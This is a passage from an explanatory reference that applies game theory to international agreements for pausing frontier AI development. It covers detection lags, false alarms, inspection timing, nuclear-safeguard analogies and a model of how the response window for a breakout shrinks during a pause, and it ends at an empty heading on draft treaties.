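Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until the countries have coordination mechanisms grounded in common knowledge of the risks, and that the countries also need ways to verify each other's commitments. Their model can't show what happens without common knowledge of the risks, because it assumes that both countries have the same information and assess it in the same way. Global games can show this by giving each country its own slightly different estimate of c. A country at the switching point then thinks it only 50%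 likely that the other will stay on the baseline, so both will stay on it only if c is above 40, instead of 20. When c is between 20 and 40, the countries can cooperate if they have common knowledge of the danger, but not if they reach almost identical estimates in private.

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2010) uses a similar model to study war. When countries have common knowledge of their situation, whether peace is possible depends on what a country would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour. When their information differs slightly, it also depends on what a country would lose by staying peaceful while its neighbour attacked, because each may attack for fear of being attacked. Larger arsenals always make peace easier to sustain under common knowledge, but they can make it harder to sustain when information differs.

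Each of the three developers faces the corresponding loss if it restrains itself while a rival advances. If an agreement raised the payoff in that case from 0 to 1, perhaps by giving developers left behind access to the violator's model, the confidence a developer needs to restrain itself would fall from two thirds to one half. In the earlier illustration, a clean report would then sustain restraint for 17 months instead of 10.

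### What people do in experiments

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had groups of 15 people choose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky one. The risky option paid an amount Y, which varied between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the group chose it. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose it. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each person saw a private number within 10 of Y.

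Behaviour differed only a little between the two kinds of session, although the theory predicts a unique outcome with private numbers and allows several with a public one. In both, people tended to take the risk when the number they saw was above some threshold. The thresholds were closer to the theory's prediction when the numbers were private, and moved towards the outcome that was best for the group when the number was public. The groups' behaviour was about equally predictable in both cases. This is mildly encouraging for developers, since public information helped people cooperate without making the outcome noticeably less predictable.

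*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker, 2014) reports an experiment that varied what participants knew about each other's knowledge. Each played a butcher or a baker who could earn a guaranteed profit alone, or a higher one by making hot dogs together, but only if both chose to. Some learned about the opportunity without knowing whether their partner had heard of it. Others knew that their partner had heard too, and a third group also knew that their partner knew they had heard. The rest learned about it from a loudspeaker announcement that everyone could hear. About 15% tried to cooperate when they had only private knowledge, about half at either of the intermediate levels, and about 85% after the loudspeaker announcement.

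Rubinstein's argument implies that a few levels of knowledge should do no good, but half the participants cooperated at the intermediate levels, which supports Lederman's view that people sensibly take such risks. However, cooperation barely rose from the first intermediate level to the second, then rose a great deal when the loudspeaker created common knowledge. The participants seem to have treated common knowledge as different in kind from a longer chain of levels.

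Their stakes were tiny, and a company's board would think for longer. Still, if B and C acted independently and cooperated at these rates, the probability that both would restrain themselves would be about 72% after a public announcement, just above the two thirds A needs, and about 25% after private messages.

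## Keeping to an agreement when violations are seen late

In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence in the others is not enough, and A also needs to expect that advancing now will cost it something later. Suppose that the three developers face the same choice every month, and that B and C can still respond to a violation once the inspectorate has reported it. (A secret advance that wins the race before anybody can respond is a separate problem.)

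### How long a lag an agreement can bear

Let $T$ be the monthly payoff to advancing alone, $C$ the payoff to joint restraint and $R$ the payoff to a race. In the table at the beginning of the report, these were 4, 3 and 1. The *discount factor* $\delta$ is the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now, and $D$ is the detection lag in months. Under the simplest rule, *grim trigger*, all developers show restraint until the inspectorate reports a violation, and then they all race permanently. Developers B and C have reason to carry out this threat, because racing is the best reply to racing.

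If A complies, it gets $C$ every month, which is worth $C/(1-\delta)$ in total. If it starts to violate the limit, it gets $T$ this month and for D more months, then $R$ for ever. A therefore complies if

$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\delta^{D+1})\,T + \delta^{D+1} R}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta^{D+1} \ge \frac{T-C}{T-R}$$

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is one third. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.349 with a lag of nine months and 0.314 with a lag of ten, so the agreement can hold with a lag of up to nine months. If δ is 0.8, it can hold only with a lag of up to three months.

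When this condition holds, B can restrain itself in June without knowing whether A is complying that month. It is enough for B to know that a report on June will arrive in time to matter to A.

The condition is a simple case of the *folk theorem*, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The economists Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the theorem holds for any two-player game and, except in degenerate cases, for games with more players.

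A low δ can reflect impatience, but δ can also stand for the probability that there will be another round, as Kinateder (2009) points out in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*. A δ of 0.9 could describe developers who don't mind waiting at all but see a 10% chance each month that the contest will end. The contest would then last ten months on average. The table gives, for three values of $T$, the longest lag in months at which the agreement can hold.

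| Monthly chance that the contest ends | Average time left | Longest lag if T = 4 | If T = 6 | If T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 months | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 months | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, the longest delay in detecting violations that the agreement can tolerate is roughly as long as the race is expected to last. An inspectorate that was fast enough last year may be too slow this year simply because the developers now expect the race to end sooner.

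Milder punishments can also deter violations when the lag is short. With δ at 0.9 and $T$ at 4, one month of racing is enough to deter a violation that the inspectorate reports in the same month. The race has to last three months if the lag is three months, and 26 months if the lag is nine.

One quick observer can partly make up for a slow one. Kinateder analyzes a three-player prisoner's dilemma with these same payoffs. Two of the players see each other's moves one period late, but the third player sees their moves immediately, and they see the third player's moves immediately. If one of the slow pair advances, the third player responds in the next period and the other slow player responds one period later. The violator gets 4 in the first period, 2 in the next, when only one rival has responded, and 1 in each period after that. Compliance requires δ to be at least 0.414, compared with 0.333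 if there were no lag and 0.577 if nobody could respond for an extra period. As long as at least one other player sees each player's moves immediately, the required δ never rises above 0.5, however slow the slowest pair is.

Developers can manage lags that vary if the lags have an upper limit. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) suggests splitting the game into separate "threads". Suppose that reports take up to two months to arrive. The developers then base their actions in April on the report about January, their actions in May on the report about February, and so on. January, April, July and October form one thread, in which every report arrives before anybody has to act on it. Each thread is in effect a game without a lag in which players move every three months, so its discount factor is $\delta^3$. With a longest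 lag of K months, it is $\delta^{K+1}$, as in the compliance condition.

This method needs dated reports, so that everyone can tell which month the evidence is about. It also needs the upper limit on the lag, so that after K months it is common knowledge that everyone has seen the evidence.

### False alarms

So far we have assumed that the inspectorate makes no mistakes. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied unreliable evidence using the example of a cartel whose members agree to keep output low. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce, and the price falls if somebody overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all spend a fixed period producing as much as they would without an agreement, and then go back to low output.

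In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so all of these price wars are set off by false alarms. The firms know this but fight them anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each of them would gain by overproducing. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of dropping below the trigger in any week, and the firms fight about one ten-week price war a year. Green and Porter argue that such episodes can help hold a cartel together, though observers used to take them as evidence that it was breaking down. They suggest American rail freight in the 1880s as a case.

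Suppose the inspectorate judges compliance partly by electricity use, which also rises when customers use a developer's existing models more. By Green and Porter's logic, A, B and C would occasionally have to race for a few months in response to an alarm that all three believed to be false. This is worse than a price war, because the models trained during the race remain after it ends.

The cartel has to punish everybody because nobody can tell from a low price who overproduced. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give a condition under which patient players can do better. The condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same pattern of public evidence as a deviation by the other. A single electricity figure for all three developers would not meet this condition, but separate meters should. If only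 A's meter showed a surge, B and C could cut A off from shared research or new chips while continuing to restrain themselves.

### Why a later report can be better

With perfect evidence, a longer lag can only hurt cooperation. But Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that when evidence is noisy, holding it back and releasing it in batches can support more cooperation.

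An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the inspectorate's monthly test has a 10% chance of raising an alarm if everyone complies and a 50% chance if one developer violates the limit. A developer that advances alone gains 1 unit a month.

- *Monthly results.* A violation raises the chance of an alarm by 40 percentage points, so the response to an alarm must cost the violator at least 2.5 (since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1). False alarms then cost each developer 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 a month on average.
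- *Results every two months, with a response only if both months show an alarm.* A violation in one of the months raises the chance of a double alarm from 1% to 5%, so the response must cost 25. But false alarms are now so rare that they cost 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 every *two* months, half as much as before. (Violating in both months gains 2 but raises the chance of a double alarm to 25%, so the same response deters that too.)

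However, the response has to be ten times as severe. Each developer loses 2 a month by racing compared with joint restraint, so imposing a loss of 25 takes more than a year of racing instead of a month or two. The total loss from an endless race is only 20 if δ is 0.9, so the scheme fails, but it is 40 if δ is 0.95, so the scheme can work.

Batching has other weaknesses when the parties are AI developers. It works only if nobody knows the interim results, but A can read its own electricity meter. If A's first month looked clean, a double alarm is no longer possible, and A can advance freely in the second month. False alarms may also come in runs, because a two-month surge in customer demand could trigger both alarms. If the inspectors have accurate evidence, such as a reliable count of chips, there are few false alarms to avoid, and waiting only adds to the lag. Batching is also dangerous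 if a developer could win the race within the extra month. It is probably best used only when the evidence is weak and ambiguous and everyone expects the contest to last for years.

### Findings that only some parties see

When several parties have to respond together, each needs to know that the others have seen the violation too. Suppose there is no inspectorate, and B and C each watch A through their own sources. B sees signs of a forbidden run and starts racing in response. If C has seen the same signs, it understands what B is doing and joins in. If it hasn't, B looks like the violator, and C may respond against B. Knowing this, B may ignore what it saw, so A has less to fear from breaking the agreement. Green and Porter avoid this problem by assuming that all firms see the same price.

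*Repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2002) shows that grim trigger often stops being an equilibrium when each player sees its own version of the evidence, however similar the versions are. This is because the rule has unlimited memory. Suppose that B's copy of the March report shows a violation, so B starts racing, but the reports for the next few months look surprisingly clean. The longer this goes on, the more likely it is that C's copy showed no violation and that C is still restraining itself. B would now rather go back to restraint, but grim trigger requires it to race for ever.

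Mailath and Morris show that a rule based only on a limited period of recent evidence, if it is an equilibrium when that evidence is public, remains an equilibrium when the evidence is nearly public. If the developers consider only the last three monthly reports, a disagreement about March no longer matters in July. Such a rule allows only short punishments, which is another reason to keep the lag short.

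The parties can also tell one another what they have seen. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers note that in 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, extended the folk theorem to players who have only private evidence but can send each other public messages about it. The players then act on the messages, which everyone hears, rather than on evidence that the others may lack.

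These messages are cheap talk, so the rules have to give everyone a reason to be honest. B might invent a violation as an excuse to race, or keep quiet about a real one to avoid a burdensome response. In one of Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers's models, the same evidence is sent to all players, but it reaches them at different times and may never reach some. Each player reports what it has received, or that it has received nothing. If the reports contradict one another, everyone reverts to the uncooperative equilibrium, which for the developers means racing.

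The scheme works if each player is very likely to receive the evidence eventually and if, when one player has waited a long time and received nothing, at least one other player has very likely received it. If the others had probably received nothing either, a player without evidence could make something up and nobody would contradict it. An agreement that relied on private reports should therefore have them sent by separate routes, because a single office might lose every copy. The model also assumes that messages between the players arrive instantly, or at least much faster than the evidence does.

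The parties need none of this if an inspectorate publishes its findings to everyone at the same time. If commercial secrets prevent full publication, it could still publish a one-line verdict on each developer and keep the evidence private.

### The objection that the game will end

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that repeated-game reasoning does not apply to superintelligence. The folk theorem relies on future rounds, but the essay argues that this race has an "absorbing" state. Once someone reaches a certain level of capability, their lead reinforces itself, the others give up, and there are no more rounds. The essay adds that the chance of this happening in any given period is not shrinking, so the probability that the game continues forever is zero, which it takes to violate a requirement of the folk theorem.

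The folk theorem does not require this. Whether the agreement can hold depends on how likely the contest is to continue for the next several months. A contest with a 5% chance of ending each month is certain to end eventually, but δ can still be 0.95, and with the original payoffs the agreement can hold despite a lag of 20 months.

A *known* final month would be much more damaging. Suppose everyone knows that the contest will end in December 2028. Nobody can punish a violation in that month, so all three developers advance. Because they will advance in December whatever happens in November, a violation in November would go unpunished too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the present. Cooperation fails in much the same way if nobody knows the date but everyone expects that, from some point on, the monthly chance of an ending will be too high for cooperation. The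 essay describes such an unravelling, in which each party also increasingly suspects that a rival has already defected.

The essay is also right that reaching the threshold is not an accident. The compliance condition assumes that the end of the contest affects all the developers alike, but here one of them may end it on purpose to win. If A can do that before a finding arrives, it never faces the punishment. The compliance condition does not cover that case, which Gan's model addresses.

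Unravelling depends on the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a developer that expects the others to restrain themselves does best to restrain itself too, even in the last month. One commenter on the essay argues that developers may be in an assurance game because, if AI systems might take control, a defector could lose along with everyone else. The commenter concedes that the temptation to defect will return as safety research succeeds and this danger recedes, so ending a pause would need careful coordination. The essayist replies that a pause favours the most reckless defectors, and that it may be impossible to tell a rival's safety research from a secret attempt to win.

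*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* also argues from *minimax regret*, a rule for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. The rule favors the option whose maximum possible regret is smallest. The essay puts the maximum regret of pausing at roughly the value of superintelligence, which a rival might win, and the maximum regret of defecting at the penalty for getting caught. Since only the first is astronomically large, the essay concludes that defecting is the rational choice.

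This result holds only if the second figure leaves out catastrophe. If defecting might lead to human extinction, its maximum regret is astronomical too, and the rule no longer clearly favours either option. According to a footnote in the essay, the result is open to dispute if the penalty could be nuclear war. Minimax regret also ignores how likely each outcome is, so it would recommend defecting even if the parties had good evidence that a rival had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting.

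### Dividing the agreement into small steps

One way to address the final-round problem is to divide a commitment into small steps and verify each step before the next begins. Suppose that A, B and C agree to retire most of their chips. A developer that kept its chips while the others retired theirs would gain 10. If the inspectorate caught it, it would lose 1 in fines and reputation, even if there were nothing left to agree on. If all three are supposed to retire their chips on a single day, each stands to gain 10 and lose only 1 by cheating, so all three cheat.

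Now suppose they retire the chips in 20 equal steps, and the inspectorate checks each step before the next. A developer that cheats on the last step gains only 0.5 and still loses 1, so nobody cheats on it. Since the last step is therefore worth reaching, a developer that cheats on the one before has even more to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. With these numbers, any division into more than ten equal steps would prevent cheating.

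This answers the essay's objection only in part. The steps take time because each has to wait for its own finding. If a finding takes one month, twenty steps take less than two years, but if it takes three months, they take five years. A few steps may also matter much more than the others. If the last tenth of A's chips is enough to win the race, cheating on the final two steps gains far more than 1.

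The method also suits a one-off concession, such as handing over chips, better than an ongoing limit. Renewing the limit every month, or even more often, would not keep the gains from a violation small, because a developer that broke it in June could go on advancing until the June violation was found. With a lag of nine months, it would have ten months' worth of gains.

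## Whether a finding arrives in time to matter

If A can win the race with six months of secret training, a finding in the ninth month comes too late to deter it. B and C learn why they lost but can no longer respond as they could in the repeated game. Such a secret advance is called a *breakout*. The *response window* is the time within which a finding must arrive for the others to still be able to respond.

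### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

A state that diverts plutonium from its civil nuclear plants needs time to turn it into a weapon, and inspectors have to detect the diversion within that time. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives two figures for each kind of material. The *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

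| Diverted material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested its processes and made the bomb's other components. They leave out the time the state needs to move the material and assemble the device.

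The agency uses conversion times to decide how often to inspect. According to the rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect a diversion in about the time that conversion takes. Monthly visits would therefore be about enough for irradiated fuel, but not for plutonium metal, which a state could take the day after a visit and finish converting weeks before the next one. The agency may accept a longer delay in detection in a state where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

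Each plant also has a quantity goal, which is that inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year. According to the American think tank FDD (2017), the agency gives this goal more weight in practice because it matters more for concluding that a state diverted nothing. States have disagreed about how quickly they need diversion to be detected. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) noted that many states were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material, and less on deterring diversion through the risk of early detection.

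An annual finding could establish that a developer kept its promise last year, but it would do little to deter a breakout that takes six months. AI developers also face a problem that nuclear inspectors mostly do not, which is that breakout times can shrink. Training a given model takes less time as a developer acquires more chips, whereas the time needed to convert plutonium metal into weapon components changes little from year to year.

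### Choosing when to inspect

Inspectors have limited resources, so they have to decide when to inspect. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game* between an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a sequence of inspections in which it matters how soon the inspector detects a violation.

A small example shows what surprise can achieve. Suppose the inspectorate takes stock at A's data centres every 31 December and can afford one more inspection during the year. Any inspection reveals a violation that is under way. If A knows that the extra inspection is on 1 July, it can start a forbidden run on 2 July and have six months. If the inspectorate instead draws the date at random, with the best choice of odds, A can expect only about 4.4 months, whenever it starts. (The best odds favour later dates up to the middle of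 August and exclude any date after that.)

The average delay no longer matters with a breakout, because the inspectorate has to catch it before it is complete. If a breakout takes seven months, one inspection at the end of June always catches it in time. If it takes five months, A can start in January or at the end of July, and no single date falls within both periods. The inspectorate's best option is then to toss a coin between the end of May and the end of July, which lowers the chance of catching A in time from 100% to 50%.

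*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. Suppose A gains 1 from a violation if inspectors don't catch it in time and loses 4 if they do. A 20% chance of inspection is then enough to deter A. But an inspectorate that expects A to comply would like to save the cost of inspecting, and A may count on it to skip inspections. If the inspectorate publicly commits to a 25% chance, A can no longer count on this and does better to comply. The inspectorate should therefore make the odds common knowledge but keep the inspection dates secret.

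### After detection

Inspectors can find a violation in time and still fail to deter it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined the likelihood that detection will deter a violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. His 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?*, argued that a country entering an agreement has to know that it could both detect a violation and respond to it politically, legally and militarily.

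Iklé doubted that many responses would work. He expected world opinion to forget quickly, and thought that an injured country might not respond to a violation in order to protect policies it considered more important. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises Iklé's distinction between *restorative* and *punitive* military responses. Restorative measures bring back the situation that existed before the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than it was then.

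Iklé considered restorative measures a weak deterrent. A violator might gain if nobody catches it and be no worse off than before the agreement if somebody does, which he described as "heads you lose, tails we're even." Punitive measures deter better but are harder on the injured country, which has to spend more on defence and risk a fiercer arms race.

How weak restorative measures are depends on how much the violator values the agreement. A country that greatly prefers mutual restraint to a race has something to lose if the race resumes, but one that signed only to slow its rivals down does not.

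### What a breakout is worth

Gan's model combines timely detection with restorative responses. It tests agreements like the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under that plan, a pause would begin in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and end in 2040. During the pause, the United States and China would each declare their computing power, train models only in audited data centres and open their research to the other.

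The model has a leader and a follower, and their game goes as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays a monitoring cost of ηm, where η is 27.
3. Each country then pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one advances, a finding arrives at a random time, at an average rate of m per month. If it arrives within the response window w, the other country can restart its own programme, and the two race. Otherwise the breakout succeeds.

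Before monitoring costs, each country's payoffs are:

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not answer | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other breaks out | S | 0.6 |

These figures come from assumptions about what the countries value. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way.

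The chance that a finding arrives within the window is $1 - e^{-mw}$. A country that expects the other to comply will comply too if

$$e^{-mw}\,T + (1 - e^{-mw})\,R \;\le\; C$$

The left-hand side is what it can expect from trying to break out. Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{T-R}{C-R} = \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383$$

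Monitoring also has to be worth its price. A country joins only if C − ηm is at least R, so that

$$m \le \frac{C-R}{\eta} = \frac{1.5}{27} \approx 0.0556$$

Some level of monitoring meets both conditions only if ξ/w is no more than 0.0556. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls cooperation *supportable* when both countries' windows are long enough. With a shorter window, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement.

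In this model, light monitoring is enough to deter a breakout. With a window of 12 months, it takes only 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months. A violator then has only a 32% chance of being caught in time, but that deters it because it risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. If it tries anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring either country will pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. The leader can therefore have good reason to believe that the follower is complying, but would probably not find out in time if that belief were wrong.

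### Why the window shrinks

The response window for a breakout by the follower depends on how quickly the follower could overtake the paused leader. The follower does its own research and also picks up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls *diffusion*. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

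A pause stops both countries' models from improving, but the countries keep adding chips. In the example, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out in month 24 has the same gap to close as in month 0, but four times the research capacity.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff to cooperation after paying for it |
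|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, deterrence lowers both countries' payoffs so much that they would rather race for a payoff of 1. Nothing visible has changed by then, since both countries have kept their promises and the follower's best model is as far behind as before.

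A fixed deadline for findings can become useless during a pause. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to report a violation within a year, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if it broke out at the start of the pause. If it breaks out in month 12 instead, it overtakes the leader 8.61 months later. A finding ten months after the breakout would meet the deadline, but the follower would already be ahead.

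### How sure the follower has to be

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this model, so each country's choice still depends on how sure it is that the other won't race. The following calculation, which is not in Gan's paper, shows that the follower has to be surer of this as the window shrinks.

Suppose the countries buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for (0.0556 findings a month), and that the leader's own breakout would take 12 months throughout, as Gan assumes. At the start, the follower does better to comply if it is at least 36% sure that the leader will. This threshold rises to 60% by month 12 and 92% by month 18, and at month 18.9 the follower has to be certain. If the countries buy only the minimum monitoring that deters a breakout, the follower has to be certain from the start, because compliance and breakout are then worth the same to it even if the leader complies.

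A signing ceremony might make the follower 60% sure, but the follower would probably need recent evidence to be 92% sure in the 18th month. So the parties' confidence in each other may fall too low before month 18.9, even if they can still afford the monitoring.

### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends on the numbers in the example, and Gan varies them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
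|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's research capacity is 42% of the leader's, up from 13% | 2.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
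| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

(The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed, so the model no longer applies.)

*Response delay.* Each month the leader takes to restart shortens its window by a month and ends the agreement about four months sooner. Delays in telling the leader about a finding also shorten the window. If the news took 14 days to arrive, as with the government office described earlier, the last supportable month would fall from 18.9 to about 17.

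A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it closes the gap with the leader. If the two have equal computing power, the follower catches up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between them can start only if monitoring gets cheaper. At half the cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so a catch-up time of 4.4 months is long enough. This is a problem for developers A, B and C, which are roughly equal in strength.

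The agreement can require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader during the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff to joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. The payoff to breaking out doesn't rise, because a violator would go back to its own weaker safety programme, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The safety research must also be verified, but there is still a gain if this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

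In Gan's model, the leader responds to a finding by restarting, which Iklé would have called a restorative measure. Restarting deters a breakout only because both countries prefer the pause to the race. The paper does not consider punitive measures, but its model can be used to estimate their effect. If the leader could lower a caught violator's payoff from 1 to 0, for example by cutting off its chip supply, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, and cooperation would be supportable until about month 31. This is nearly as good as halving the cost of monitoring.

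### How much weight the dates can bear

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper by one economist, Gan, who used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and then checked the output. Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries, not predictions of how long a treaty would last. They also aren't forecasts for Plan A, because the example freezes development when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well before the level at which Plan A would pause, and lasts three years instead of Plan A's five.

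The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. By Gan's calculation, a follower that broke out at the start could overtake the leader and still lose the longer race. If the leader waited out all 36 months and then restarted, it would be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it to weaken the leader before month 39.6.

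How long the agreement can last also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the scenario behind the simulations, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. When Gan uses the scenario's risks in the game, the leader would rather let the follower break out than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The claim that the window shrinks is therefore much more robust than any particular date.

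### If the parties dispute the finding

Findings in this model are always true and seen by everyone, but neither assumption is safe. If false alarms turned one in ten otherwise successful pauses into a race, the payoff to joint restraint would fall from 2.5 to 2.35, and the critical window would rise to 9.8 months. On this rough calculation, which again is not in the paper, cooperation would be supportable until about month 8.

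People can dispute true findings too. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how the United States failed in the 1980s to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and how allies and others still distrusted American claims twenty years later. He adds that some allies must have found it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. If the leader spends two months persuading its own government or its allies that a finding is correct, this has the same effect as a two-month delay in restarting, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9.

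With only two parties, the leader could restart based on evidence only it had seen. Making that evidence public would still help, because otherwise the follower could call the restart the first violation.

### A third party

Gan does not model a third party. The extension below was made for this reference. It keeps the paper's values wherever possible, and nobody has reviewed it.

Suppose three equal countries would share strategic control equally, so that each gets a third of it instead of half. Joint restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.2 = 1.9 to each, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.8 = 0.6. A successful breakout still brings full control and is worth 3.2. This gives

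$$\xi = \ln\frac{3.2 - 0.6}{1.9 - 0.6} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

With three countries, each will pay for at most 1.3 / 27, or 0.048, findings a month, and the critical window is 14.4 months. Even the 12-month window at the start of Gan's pause is too short, so three countries could not begin an agreement that two could sustain for a year and a half. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the critical window to 7.2 months and let the agreement last until about month 17.

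The threat to restart is also weaker. A three-way race is worth 0.6 to a country, the same as staying paused while the violator breaks out. If a third racer adds any risk of catastrophe, both countries that kept to the pause would rather stay paused, so no amount of monitoring will deter a violation.

A small third party may be the hardest to hold to the agreement. A country that expected only a tenth of the control would gain little from joint restraint and a great deal from a breakout. By the same calculation, its critical window would be about 30 months. It is probably far behind, so it might need longer than that to catch up. But the others would have to watch it as its stock of chips grew, even if it had never been close to the frontier.

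The injured countries would also have to respond together. Roberts observes that when a treaty has many members, a violation may not threaten most of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breach of its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. A third party that felt safe from the violator might leave the response to the leader, or keep selling the violator chips. But a third party willing to act could make punishment more severe, particularly if it controlled part of the chip supply. In the two-country example, a severe enough punishment added about a year to the agreement.

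Three countries would therefore need findings that all of them accept quickly. If only the leader accepts a finding and restarts, it may look like the violator. Any time the third country then spends deciding who broke the agreement leaves less time to respond.

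## What AI verification can show, how fast and to whom

So far, the inspectorate has issued findings without any account of how it reaches them. To report that A complied in April, it has to learn what A's chips did that month and be reasonably sure that A had no others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations, in which each party reports the large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. A verifier then has four things to establish:

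1. The declared computations took place as the party described them.
2. They complied with the rules.
3. The party did not use its declared chips for anything else.
4. It has no undeclared clusters large enough to matter.

A party that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 10% at hidden ones, the party will use a hidden site, and the chance of catching it is 10%.

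### A draft treaty

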